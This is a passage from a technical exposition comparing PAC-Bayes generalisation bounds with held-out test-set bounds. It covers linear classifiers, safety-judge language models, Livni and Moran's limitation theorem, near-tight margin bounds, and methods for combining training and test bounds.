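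- Cross-validation uses ten parts here, so each of its ten classifiers has a tenth of the labelled data as its held-out set.

In both cases, we compute a held-out bound for each of the ten classifiers, using $\delta/10$ in place of $\delta$, and average the ten bounds. The average is a valid bound on the error of a classifier that picks one of the ten at random for each prediction.

The table shows the eight data sets on which Kääriäinen and Langford computed the margin bound. All numbers are percentages, and the last two rows are for the task of telling handwritten zeros from other digits.

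| Data set | Error, held-out method | Held-out bound | Bagging bound | Cross-validation bound | Error, Gibbs classifier | PAC-Bayes bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian credit | 13.04 | 31.12 | 23.29 | 32.30 | 21.88 | 42.15 |
| Breast cancer | 1.45 | 11.55 | 8.60 | 16.29 | 8.12 | 25.61 |
| Diabetes | 19.22 | 36.90 | 33.63 | 42.71 | 27.27 | 42.04 |
| Fourclass | 19.54 | 28.75 | 22.98 | 32.23 | 25.17 | 41.67 |
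| German credit | 30.90 | 42.27 | 38.20 | 47.19 | 47.90 | 53.87 |
| Heart | 20.37 | 50.10 | 36.56 | 52.91 | 42.59 | 52.69 |
| MNIST zeros, full | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 2.52 |
| MNIST zeros, 10,000 examples | 0.57 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 5.75 |

The PAC-Bayes bound was looser than the held-out bound on all eight data sets. The gap was only 2.6 percentage points on the heart data set, but on the two MNIST tasks the PAC-Bayes bound was about five times as large as the held-out bound. The PAC-Bayes bound was slightly tighter than the cross-validation bound on the diabetes and heart data sets.

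The Gibbs classifier also made more errors than the classifier from the held-out method. On the German credit data it was wrong 47.9 per cent of the time, little better than random guessing. With so little evidence, the bound is lowest at a small scale, which makes the predictions very noisy.

Bagging gave the tightest bound on all eight data sets because it tests each classifier on more than a third of the labelled data instead of a tenth. But each classifier trains on fewer distinct examples. On the German credit data, for instance, the bagged classifier's error was 33.9 per cent, compared with 30.9 per cent for the held-out method. Kääriäinen and Langford found that the bounds for the randomised classifiers were best with few subsamples, since each additional subsample loosens the binomial bounds. In the extreme case, leave-one-out cross-validation, each classifier is tested on a single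 example, and the bound is useless even if there are no errors.

The four bounds in the second table all apply to the deterministic classifier trained on all the labelled data. Each is the sum of a bound from the first table, computed with $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$, and a bound on the disagreement rate.

| Data set | Error | From the held-out bound | From bagging | From cross-validation | From PAC-Bayes |
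| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian credit | 15.51 | 45.16 | 38.64 | 43.27 | 73.52 |
| Breast cancer | 2.17 | 21.58 | 17.91 | 25.37 | 46.03 |
| Diabetes | 21.04 | 49.43 | 50.52 | 54.49 | 71.03 |
| Fourclass | 18.39 | 38.33 | 41.67 | 43.46 | 77.05 |
| German credit | 30.90 | 55.65 | 62.18 | 59.42 | 113.74 |
| Heart | 20.74 | 78.75 | 65.68 | 77.85 | 113.20 |
| MNIST zeros, full | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 3.43 |
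| MNIST zeros, 10,000 examples | 0.61 | 1.97 | 1.78 | 2.58 | 8.42 |

The PAC-Bayes route gave the loosest bound on every data set. Its bound is the sum of two bounds, so it can exceed 100 per cent, as it did on German credit and heart. A Gibbs classifier that is close to random guessing has a bound above one half and disagrees with the deterministic classifier on nearly half the inputs. Doubling the Gibbs bound instead also gives more than 100 per cent on both data sets.

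None of the methods did well on the small, noisy data sets. On the heart data set, the best bound was 65.68 per cent for a classifier that misclassified 20.74 per cent of the examples. The conversion loosens the bound considerably here, and anyone who can accept a classifier trained on slightly less data gets a much better guarantee of 50.10 per cent from the plain held-out bound.

Langford's blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* similarly rates bounds from held-out labels as the best available for finding out how well a predictor will work in future. It calls training bounds "not very effective" for that purpose, though useful for understanding learning and designing algorithms. It lists the margin bound for support vector machines among bounds that "almost work".

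### Thirty examples and an optimised bound

Both studies center the prior at the origin. A learned prior narrows the gap, but a held-out bound can still be lower. For example, Germain and colleagues' learned prior gave a Gibbs bound of 0.062 for telling handwritten 0s from 8s with 500 examples. If we instead trained on half of those examples and the classifier made 3 errors on the other 250, the held-out bound would be 0.031.

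Langford suggested that training bounds might be tighter than held-out bounds at smaller sample sizes, where holding out data hurts most. Foong and colleagues tested this with samples of 30 and 60 examples and $\delta = 0.1$. To find out how tight the bounds could be in principle, they optimised everything the theorem allows them to choose.

Foong and colleagues used artificial problems with inputs between $-2$ and 2 and labels given by the sign of a random smooth curve. The two classes were about equally common. The classifiers were linear in a set of features of the input, and the prior and posterior were Gaussian with full covariance matrices. For each type of bound, they trained a separate neural network on 80,000 such problems. The network took a whole data set as input and produced the posterior, and it was trained to make the average bound as low as possible. For each new data set,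 they then improved the posterior further by gradient descent on the bound.

The prior could also depend on part of the sample, from 0 to 80 per cent. The held-out methods used the same kind of network, trained to minimise the held-out error. Foong and colleagues estimated each method's average bound on 1024 new problems.

The binary-kl bound was the loosest. Catoni's bound, with its constant $C$ learned across problems, was tighter, and so was a bound with a learned function for comparing empirical and true risk. These two bounds were nearly identical, and both came very close to the binary-kl expression without its logarithmic term. On average, no bound from Germain and colleagues' general theorem can be lower than that expression, so a better comparison function could hardly have tightened the bounds on these problems.

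With 40 per cent of the data used for the prior, the two best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than every held-out bound in Chernoff form. The exact binomial held-out bound was tighter than both, and the lowest bound came from training on 40 per cent of the data and testing on the other 60 per cent. For a sample of 30, that split gives 12 training examples and 18 held-out ones. If the classifier makes one error on the 18, the exact bound is 0.20 and the Chernoff form gives 0.24. When the posterior equals the prior, the best PAC-Bayes expression reduces to the Chernoff form, so PAC-Bayes starts out looser than the exact bound. Foong and colleagues leave open whether some PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the exact binomial bound.

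However, the classifier with the tightest guarantee was not the most accurate. At the 40 per cent split, the held-out classifier had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes classifier, because it had learned from 12 examples while the PAC-Bayes posterior had learned from all 30. Someone who has 30 examples and needs accurate predictions might accept the looser bound. The PAC-Bayes prior was learned from 80,000 similar problems, which few users have, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound would do as well on 30 real examples.

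### Judges built from language models

The most recent large comparison shows how tight a bound can be when the learned part of a model is tiny, although it does not involve linear classifiers. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) study safety judges, which are language models that read a prompt and a response and classify them as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, to four benchmarks with 792 to 300,567 training examples.

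The bound covers the small set of numbers that the adaptation learns, while the original weights stay fixed. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the adaptation in the usual way.
2. Round each learned number to a few bits.
3. Compress the result and count its length in bits.
4. Use a prior that gives a judge with a description of $\ell$ bits a probability of about $2^{-\ell}$, and a posterior with all its mass on the trained judge.

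The KL divergence is then about $\ell \ln 2$, plus a few nats for encoding the length. Because the posterior is a single judge, the bound applies to the deterministic judge in use without being doubled. This bound is essentially the Occam's razor bound in Chernoff form, with one extra logarithmic term.

The most compact version of the adaptation uses one two-bit number per layer and one shared 16-bit scale. For the Llama Guard model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, that is 80 bits, or about 63 nats with the overhead. If such a judge erred on 20 per cent of the training examples, the bound at $\delta = 0.05$ would be 0.40 with 792 examples and 0.21 with 300,567. Standard fine-tuning with LoRA, which learns low-rank changes to the weight matrices, needs between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark. Its bounds were vacuous in every case, even on that benchmark.

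The compact adaptation gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. On the largest benchmark, BeaverTails, its bounds on the error rate were between 0.169 and 0.226, and its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. The table gives the results for the Llama Guard model with 1 billion weights, using the adaptation with the lowest bound.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
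| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egida | 792 | 0.204 | 0.394 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1344 | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.287 | 0.316 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.213 | 0.226 |

In an appendix, Lamb and colleagues compare these bounds with held-out bounds in Chernoff form. They hold out between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the training data for the held-out bound and use all the training data for the PAC-Bayes bound. When little data was held out, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter on every benchmark, by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter when about 10 per cent of the data was held out on these two benchmarks, and about 1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

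The large gaps at small held-out shares are a poor guide to what a careful user would get. One per cent of Egida is 8 examples, and a judge with no errors on them still has a bound of 0.31. Holding out ten per cent, or 79 examples, is a modest sacrifice for a better guarantee. The exact binomial bound would have needed an even smaller share.

Holding out a tenth of the data also seems not to have hurt accuracy much. In a second comparison, Lamb and colleagues trained judges on 90 per cent of the data and chose among nine settings by the error on the remaining 10 per cent. These judges had an average test error of 0.209, compared with 0.217 for judges trained on all the data and chosen by the lowest bound. The two sets of judges also differed in the settings chosen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on fewer examples.

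Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound gives no insight into why a judge generalises, because an adaptation of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same bound if they make the same number of held-out errors. This matters for research into what makes models generalise, but not for someone who only wants to know how often a judge will err, because the held-out errors already reflect any overfitting.

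### Linear classifiers on pretrained features

The linear counterpart of these judges is a classifier trained on the output of a large network whose weights stay fixed. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's output for the input $x$, the margin bound applies with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. Like the prior, the features must not depend on the examples used for the bound. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) states this condition for a last layer trained with squared loss, and Lamb and colleagues' bounds have a similar requirement for the original judge. The requirement is difficult to check for a pretrained model and a public benchmark, since the benchmark may have been in the model's training data.

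Without pretrained features, the PAC-Bayes bound for a linear classifier can be very loose even with a lot of data. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (October 2026) trains a linear classifier with 7850 weights on the 60,000 MNIST training images. It gives a classical PAC-Bayes bound of 45.2 per cent for this classifier, whose error rates were between 7.4 and 7.7 per cent. With 10,000 held-out images and an error rate of 7.65 per cent, the held-out bound at $\delta = 0.05$ is 8.1 per cent.

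Researchers have also computed bounds for classifiers that use language model embeddings. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) evaluates its bounds on classification heads trained on embeddings from small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to detect hate speech on Twitter.

Another way to learn only a few numbers is to average the weights of several pretrained models and learn only the averaging coefficients. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* obtains non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds this way with as few as 100 labelled examples and models as large as the 7-billion-weight Mistral. It argues that splitting such a small sample would harm the model and leave too few examples for a reliable check. Even with 100 examples, though, a non-vacuous bound is a low standard. If we trained on 80 of them and the model made no errors on the other 20, the held-out bound at $\delta = 0.05$ would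 be 0.14. With 4 errors on the 20, it would be 0.40, and a PAC-Bayes bound that uses all 100 examples would have a better chance of being competitive.

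## Why the bounds are loose

In the running example, a classifier that misclassifies 2 per cent of its 1000 training examples gets an upper bound of 24.6 per cent on its true error. Some of the gap between these two figures comes from the derivation, some comes from the choice of Gaussians, and some would remain for any bound that uses only the margins.

### Splitting up the gap

The table adds sources of looseness one at a time, in the order of the derivation. The last column is for 100,000 examples with the same proportions of margins, where the best scale is about 18.

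| After adding | 1000 examples, $\mu = 8$ | 100,000 examples, $\mu = 18$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (training error of $w$) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Noise in the Gibbs predictions | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| KL divergence | 0.110 | 0.032 |
| Logarithmic term | 0.123 | 0.032 |
| Doubling | 0.246 | 0.064 |

With 1000 examples the total gap is 0.226. The noise adds 0.020, the KL divergence 0.070, the logarithmic term 0.013 and the doubling 0.123. The doubling repeats everything before it, so if we assign each repeated part to its source, the KL divergence accounts for 0.14 of the gap, or about 60 per cent.

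With 100,000 examples the KL divergence matters much less, and the doubling alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the remaining gap. A learned prior therefore helps most with small samples, because it lowers the KL divergence. For large samples, the most useful improvement is a tighter bound on the error of $w$ in terms of the Gibbs classifier's error.

The split between noise and KL divergence depends on the order of the rows. If the Gibbs classifier made no more training errors than $w$, with the same KL divergence of 32, its bound would be 0.089 instead of 0.123. Measured this way, the noise costs 0.034 instead of 0.020. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, explain why when they write the usual bounds in the approximate form

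$$R(Q)-\hat R(Q) \;\lesssim\; C_1\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(Q)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{m}.$$

The empirical risk multiplies the KL divergence inside the square root, so the larger one is, the more the other loosens the bound. A KL divergence of 32 would add 0.031 to the bound if there were no training errors, but it adds 0.070 when the empirical Gibbs risk is 0.040. Gaussian noise raises the empirical risk even when $w$ fits the sample perfectly.

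Foong and colleagues proved that the general theorem cannot be made tighter than the binary-kl expression without its $\ln(m+1)$, so at most that part of the logarithmic term could be removed. In the running example, that expression is 0.114. Langford asked in 2002 whether it can be proved as a bound, and the question is still open.

Sampling error is a small part of the gap. If $w$ made 20 errors on 1000 fresh examples, the exact held-out bound would be 0.029.

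### A narrow gap between the classes

Suppose the input is a single number, 0.495 for every negative example and 0.505 for every positive one, and the two classes are equally common. A threshold at 0.5 makes no errors. With features $(x, 1)$, this classifier has weights $(1, -0.5)$. A positive example has score 0.005, and dividing by the lengths of the weight and feature vectors, each about 1.12, gives a normalised margin of 0.004.

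The Gibbs classifier errs with probability $\bar F(0.004\mu)$. Reducing this to 2.3 per cent requires $\mu = 500$ and a KL divergence of 125,000 nats, or 125 nats for each of 1000 examples. No value of $\mu$ gives a bound below 0.57, the value at $\mu$ near zero, where the classifier guesses at random. The bound falls below one half only with more than 100,000 examples. We would need about 5.6 million examples to match the KL divergence per example of a classifier with margin 0.3 and 1000 examples.

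Held-out testing gives a tight bound here. If we train on 500 examples, any reasonable method puts the threshold between 0.495 and 0.505. The classifier then makes no errors on the other 500, so its held-out bound is 0.006.

The prior gives probability 0.0013 to weight vectors that put the threshold in the gap with the positive side on the right. If we take the prior restricted to these weight vectors as the posterior, the KL divergence is only 6.7 nats and the empirical Gibbs risk is zero. The bound with 1000 examples is then 0.016 for the Gibbs classifier and 0.033 after doubling. The unit-variance Gaussian gives such a loose bound because its noise is equally large in every direction, so its centre must be very far out to keep its draws inside such a thin wedge. Narrowing the noise adds little to the KL divergence with two weights, but it adds hundreds of nats with a thousand, as the calculation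 for general covariances showed.

A prior learned from half the data also tightens the bound in this case. Since all examples lie at two points, a support vector machine trained on the first 500 finds the same direction as one trained on all 1000, provided both classes occur in the first half. The user can centre the prior at a distance $\eta = 2000$ along that direction, choosing this length from the margins in the first half. A posterior with the same centre has zero KL divergence from the prior and a Gibbs risk of practically zero. The bound computed from the other 500 examples is 0.018 for the Gibbs classifier and 0.037 for $w$. If the full sample had moved the threshold by 0.001, a tenth of the gap, the KL divergence would be 1.3 nats and the Gibbs bound 0.021.

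Moving the origin was enough for the students' marks, but here the feature also has to be rescaled. Subtracting 0.5 from $x$ leaves features of $\pm 0.005$ next to a constant 1, so the margin only rises to 0.005. Multiplying by 200 as well raises it to 0.71. Someone who knows the gap's location and width beforehand can do both, and learning a prior from the data provides the same information.

With the restricted prior, the PAC-Bayes bound gets looser as the gap shrinks. Each tenfold reduction in the gap makes the good region ten times smaller and adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, without limit. The problem is no harder with a smaller gap, because 500 held-out examples without an error give a bound of 0.006 whatever the gap's width.

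### Livni and Moran's theorem

In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Livni and Moran proved that no choice of algorithm and prior can prevent this growth. They study thresholds on the natural numbers, where the classifier $h_k$ predicts $+1$ for $x > k$ and $-1$ otherwise. These are linear classifiers in one dimension, and they are easy to learn when the source is error-free, meaning that some threshold is always right. Fewer than 50 examples are then enough for any rule that picks a threshold consistent with the sample to have a true risk below one quarter with probability at least 0.99.

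The result is as follows. For every sample size $m$, every algorithm that turns a sample $S$ into a posterior $Q_S$, and every number $N$, there is an error-free source $D$ such that, for every prior $P$,

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\,\|\,P) > N \;\text{ or }\; R(Q_S) > \tfrac14\Big) \geq \tfrac1{16}.$$

If the algorithm's risk exceeds one quarter with probability at most 0.01, the KL divergence must exceed $N$ with probability at least 0.05. Since $N$ can be arbitrarily large, the PAC-Bayes bound can be valid but uninformative even when the classifier is good.

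Livni and Moran define a PAC-Bayes bound as a limit on the true Gibbs risk that combines the empirical risk with a term that grows with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)/m$, for a prior that does not depend on the sample. They state McAllester's square-root form. Their sources are error-free, a case in which the tighter bounds of Seeger and Catoni shrink as $1/m$, and they note that their result also applies to those bounds. The result does not depend on the Gaussian posterior or on any particular prior.

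The hard source depends on the algorithm but not on the prior, so even a prior designed with full knowledge of the source fails. Livni and Moran also show that no single source is hard for all algorithms. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can list about 20 thresholds such that every other threshold agrees with one of them on at least 95 per cent of inputs. A learner that chooses only from this list, with a uniform prior over it, never has a KL divergence above $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. A different source could have all its inputs between two neighbouring thresholds on the list, and this learner would then do badly.

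So the proof has to construct a bad source for each algorithm. It goes roughly like this:

1. **Find a region where the algorithm is predictable.** An algorithm might treat the number 17 specially for no reason. Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns inside large structures, guarantees a large set of inputs on which the algorithm does almost nothing of the kind. On this set, its probability of predicting $+1$ at $x$ depends essentially only on the order and labels of the sample points and on how many of them are at or below $x$.
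2. **Choose the source.** It draws inputs uniformly from that set and labels them by a threshold in the middle.
3. **Find a jump.** An algorithm that learns must predict $+1$ with low probability at the left end and high probability at the right end. The probability changes only at the $m$ sample points, so at one of them it must jump by an amount of order $1/m$.
4. **Move that point.** If we slide the sample point within the space between its neighbours, the order of the sample stays the same, so the jump moves with it. The algorithm therefore has a different posterior for each possible position. Repeated draws from a posterior reveal where its jump is, and no single prior can give high probability to all the positions at once.

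When a jump of size $1/m$ occurs at a random one of $\ell$ possible positions, the KL divergence is at least of order $\ln \ell/m^2$, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

For example, suppose a learner puts its whole posterior on the threshold at the largest negative example. If the examples are drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to $n$ and the correct threshold is in the middle, the KL divergence averages about $\ln(n/m)+1$ for $m$ examples, even with the best prior for this distribution. With 1000 examples, that is 7.9 nats for $n = 10^6$ and 21.7 for $n = 10^{12}$.

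The theorem rules out little when the inputs are numbers a computer can store. A uniform prior over all $2^{64}$ thresholds on 64-bit integers gives each threshold a KL divergence of 44.4 nats, so with 1000 examples and no training errors the bound is 0.053. Livni and Moran's lower limit on the KL divergence involves a logarithm of $n$ taken $m$ times, and for $n = 2^{64}$ it imposes no constraint. They call this mild dependence on $n$ perhaps the biggest caveat of the result. They leave open whether some algorithm could have a useful PAC-Bayes bound with a sample size that grows only as $\log^* n$, the number of times one must take the logarithm of $n$ to reach 1 or below (5 for $2^{64}$).

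*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) summarizes work by several groups that places the result in a general pattern. A class of classifiers has a learner whose KL divergence grows more slowly than the sample size, with a prior that may depend on the source, exactly when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner who predicts labels one at a time, when some classifier in the class fits all the labels. For thresholds on $n$ points, an adversary can force about $\log_2 n$ mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range, so the dimension is infinite on the natural numbers. Linear classifiers with a guaranteed minimum margin do have a learner whose KL divergence grows this slowly. Livni and Moran's theorem does not conflict with the margin bound, because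 the sources that make the KL divergence large also make the margins small.

### Priors that avoid the theorem

The theorem assumes a prior that does not depend on the sample, so whether it applies to a particular prior depends on what information may be used to choose that prior.

| The prior may depend on | Does the theorem apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing but the class of classifiers | Yes |
| The source | Yes |
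| One part of the sample, with the bound computed on the rest | No |
| The training sample pooled with a second sample | No |

Priors centred on an unknown property of the source, such as the average of $y\,x$, can't avoid a large KL divergence. In the narrow-gap example, that average is $(0.005, 0)$, which points 27 degrees away from the right classifier. At $\mu = 500$, the KL divergence from a prior centred along this direction is at least 25,000 nats.

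**Learning the prior from part of the sample.** Learning the prior from the first half of the sample can avoid the theorem's limit. If a learner trains only on that half and leaves the posterior equal to the prior, the KL divergence is zero for every source. This works because the second half serves as a test set, and the result is a slightly weaker held-out bound. A posterior that also learns from the second half adds to the KL divergence, and for a fixed first half, the theorem applies to that further learning. However, the hard source in the theorem may be different for each first half, whereas a real source stays the same.

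Grünwald and colleagues imagine a second "ghost" sample, the same size as the training sample, and pair each training example with a ghost example. The prior may depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair is the training example. They call such priors "almost exchangeable", a term from Audibert's 2004 thesis. Catoni also uses an unobserved second sample, which can be several times as large as the first. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, an earlier treatment of the same idea, finds that a larger second sample significantly improves the bound in some noisy situations.

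The method works for thresholds because they can label 1000 training and 1000 ghost examples in at most 2001 ways, however many natural numbers there are. A prior that spreads its weight evenly over one threshold for each labelling gives a KL divergence of at most about $\ln 2000 = 7.6$ nats. The learner must always choose a threshold from this list, for example the smallest one with the fewest training errors. For classes of Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, the limit is $d\ln(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The proof stays valid because, once the pairs of training and ghost examples are fixed, a fair coin could have decided which member of each pair the learner saw. The proof then averages over these coin tosses instead of over samples, and the prior does not depend on the tosses. Nobody has to collect the ghost sample, because the limit on the KL divergence holds for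 every possible one.

This answers Livni and Moran in theory, but Grünwald and colleagues' theorem is about rates, and its constants are large. For an error-free source, 1000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the term that accounts for $\delta$ alone is about 16, and it falls below 0.1 only with about 27 million examples. Pooling can give much tighter bounds. The classical theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which also uses a second sample, gives an upper bound of 0.033 for a threshold that makes no errors on 1000 examples.

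### How close margin bounds are to the best possible

Livni and Moran's sources have margins that shrink towards zero. When the margins stay large, researchers have determined almost exactly how good a margin bound can be. Suppose that no example is longer than 1, and let $\hat L_\gamma(w)$ be the fraction of the $m$ training examples with $y\,w\cdot x/\|w\| \leq \gamma$. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $w$ and all $\gamma > 0$,

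$$R(w) \leq \hat L_\gamma(w) + c\left(\sqrt{\hat L_\gamma(w)\,B}+B\right), \qquad B = \frac{\ln m}{\gamma^2 m}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m},$$

for some constant $c$. Larsen and Schalburg sharpen this to

$$R(w) \leq \hat L_\gamma(w) + c\left(\sqrt{\hat L_\gamma(w)\left(\frac{\ln(e/\hat L_\gamma(w))}{\gamma^2m}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{m}\right)}+\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2m)}{\gamma^2m}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

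for margins $\gamma \geq 1/\sqrt m$. Grønlund and colleagues also prove the lower limit that this matches. For any $\tau$ between 0 and 1, there is a source for which, with constant probability, some weight vector has $\hat L_\gamma(w) \leq \tau$ and

$$R(w) \geq \hat L_\gamma(w) + c'\left(\sqrt{\frac{\tau\ln(e/\tau)}{\gamma^2m}}+\frac{\ln(\gamma^2m)}{\gamma^2m}\right).$$

The 2025 improvement shrinks the square-root term by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\ln m/\ln(e/\hat L_\gamma)}$. With 1000 examples, a tenth of them below the margin, this limit is 1.4. Larsen and Schalburg acknowledge that the gain could be seen as small.

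Langford's PAC-Bayes bound has the best possible form when every training example has margin at least $\gamma$. With $\mu^2 = 2\ln(\gamma^2m)/\gamma^2$, the noise flips an example with probability at most $1/(2\gamma^2m)$, and the KL divergence divided by $m$ is $\ln(\gamma^2m)/(\gamma^2m)$, so doubling the bound changes only the constant. But when some examples have margin below $\gamma$, the doubled bound approaches $2\hat L_\gamma(w)$ as the sample grows, while the bounds of Grønlund and colleagues and of Larsen and Schalburg approach $\hat L_\gamma(w)$.

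Neither of these two proofs needs the factor of two. Both replace $w$ with a random approximation, much as PAC-Bayes replaces it with a noisy draw, and count an error whenever the approximation's margin on an example is at most $\gamma/2$. The approximation rarely shifts a margin by as much as $\gamma/2$, so an example that $w$ gets wrong nearly always counts as an error, and one that $w$ classifies with a margin above $\gamma$ hardly ever does. For the few examples where the outcome does change, Grønlund and colleagues add the changes for the sample and the source, as if both made the bound worse. Larsen and Schalburg subtract one from the other, because the same approximation causes nearly the same change in both, and this gives their bound its smaller square-root term.

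### A rate that cannot be improved can still give poor numbers

The formulas leave $c$ unspecified. In the running example with $\gamma$ just below 0.3, $\hat L_\gamma$ is 0.1, and Larsen and Schalburg's formula gives $0.1 + 0.129c$. If $c$ were 1, the bound would be 0.229, slightly tighter than the 0.246 from doubling. If $c$ were 2, it would be 0.358, which is looser than doubling despite the better rate. A matching lower limit establishes how a bound must change with the margin and the sample size, but neither proof is designed to find the constant.

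The lower limit also concerns the worst source and, for that source, a badly chosen weight vector. Grønlund and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out an algorithm that avoids such vectors. They therefore prove a second limit that applies to every learning algorithm. For each algorithm there is a source on which, with probability at least 1/100, some weight vector has $\hat L_\gamma < \tau$, while the true risk of the algorithm's own choice is at least

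$$\tau + c''\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^2m}+\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{\gamma^2m}}\right).$$

This result covers margins below 1/40, so it does not apply to a margin of 0.3.

A simple data distribution shows why $1/(\gamma^2m)$ appears. Suppose the inputs are $d$ perpendicular unit vectors, all equally likely, and a coin toss fixes the label of each in advance. The weight vector whose entries are the labels divided by $\sqrt d$ classifies every input correctly with margin $1/\sqrt d$. With $d = 62{,}500$, that margin is 0.004, as in the narrow-gap example. But after 1000 examples the learner has seen fewer than 2 per cent of the inputs and must guess the labels of the rest, so its true risk is about 0.49.

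In both cases, some weight vector classifies all 1000 training examples correctly with margin 0.004, but the true risk is zero in one case and nearly one half in the other. A bound that uses only the margins and the sample size must hold in both cases, so it must be at least 0.49 for the threshold at 0.5. The held-out bound of 0.006 instead depends on how this one classifier did on 500 fresh examples. In the case with 62,500 directions, the classifier would have misclassified about half of them.

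## Reporting a PAC-Bayes bound together with a held-out estimate

Suppose the linear classifier $w$ of the running example, trained on 1000 examples, makes 6 errors on 300 held-out examples. With $\delta = 0.05$, we now have four numbers.

| Number | Value | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out estimate | 0.020 | The best single guess at the true risk of $w$ |
| Held-out bound | 0.039 | A ceiling for $w$ alone, if the 300 examples had no part in choosing it |
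| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.123 | A ceiling for the Gibbs classifier, valid for every $w$ and $\mu$ at once |
| PAC-Bayes bound, doubled | 0.246 | A ceiling for the deterministic classifier, valid for every $w$ at once |

The held-out estimate belongs in any report, because an upper bound alone doesn't indicate the likely error rate. If we replace $w$ with a different weight vector because of the 300 held-out results, the held-out bound no longer applies, but the PAC-Bayes bound for the new vector is as valid as the one for $w$.

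### Quoting the smaller of two ceilings

A reader who sees bounds of 0.039 and 0.246 side by side will remember the smaller one. But each bound may fail with probability up to 0.05, so the smaller of the two may fail with probability up to 0.10. Langford (2002), in *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds*, corrects for this by computing each bound with $\delta/2$ and reporting the minimum, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ by the union bound.

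In the example, the held-out bound at 0.025 is 0.043 and the doubled PAC-Bayes bound is 0.248, so we quote 0.043. Including the PAC-Bayes bound raised the quoted bound by 0.004 with no benefit. It would have helped if the held-out set had consisted of 10 examples with one error. The held-out bound at 0.025 would then be 0.445, and we would quote 0.248.

The shares of $\delta$ need not be equal. Giving 0.045 to the held-out bound and 0.005 to the PAC-Bayes bound yields upper bounds of 0.040 and 0.252, respectively. This split makes sense for anyone who expects the held-out bound to be smaller, but the shares must be fixed before computing either bound.

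### Multiplying the two tails

Taking the minimum ignores the larger bound entirely, although the training sample and the held-out sample are separate pieces of evidence against a high true risk. Langford's paper also has a method that uses both. For each candidate value $p$ of the true risk, compute two tail probabilities:

- The held-out tail is the probability of so few held-out errors if the true risk were $p$.
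- The training tail is the smallest $\delta'$ at which the training bound would still exclude $p$.

We then exclude $p$ if the product of the two tails is at most a threshold $t$. Two independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 have a product below $t$ with probability $t(1-\ln t)$, so for $\delta = 0.05$ the threshold is $t = 0.0087$. The method is valid because training ends before we look at the held-out examples. Whatever happened in training, the held-out tail is at most $u$ with probability at most $u$, for any $u$ between 0 and 1.

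For the PAC-Bayes bound on $m$ examples, solving the theorem for $\delta'$ gives the training tail (or 1, if the formula exceeds 1):

$$\delta'(p) = (m+1)\,\exp\!\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,p)\big).$$

The Gibbs classifier with the learned prior had a KL divergence of 1, an empirical risk of 0.0214 on 500 examples and a PAC-Bayes bound of 0.064. Suppose we also run it on 100 held-out examples, drawing a fresh weight vector for each, and it makes 2 errors. The held-out bound is then 0.062, about the same as the PAC-Bayes bound.

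| Candidate true risk | Held-out tail | Training tail | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.055 | 0.082 | 1 | 0.082 |
| 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.23 | 0.013 |
| 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.16 | 0.0086 |
| 0.070 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

The combined ceiling is 0.061, slightly below both separate bounds, while splitting $\delta$ equally would give 0.066.

For the deterministic classifier $w$, which made 6 errors on 300 held-out examples, multiplying the tails gives a looser bound. The doubled PAC-Bayes bound excludes no risk near 0.04, so its tail there is 1, and the held-out tail has to fall to 0.0087 by itself. The resulting bound is 0.049, compared with 0.043 for the equal split and 0.039 for the held-out bound alone.

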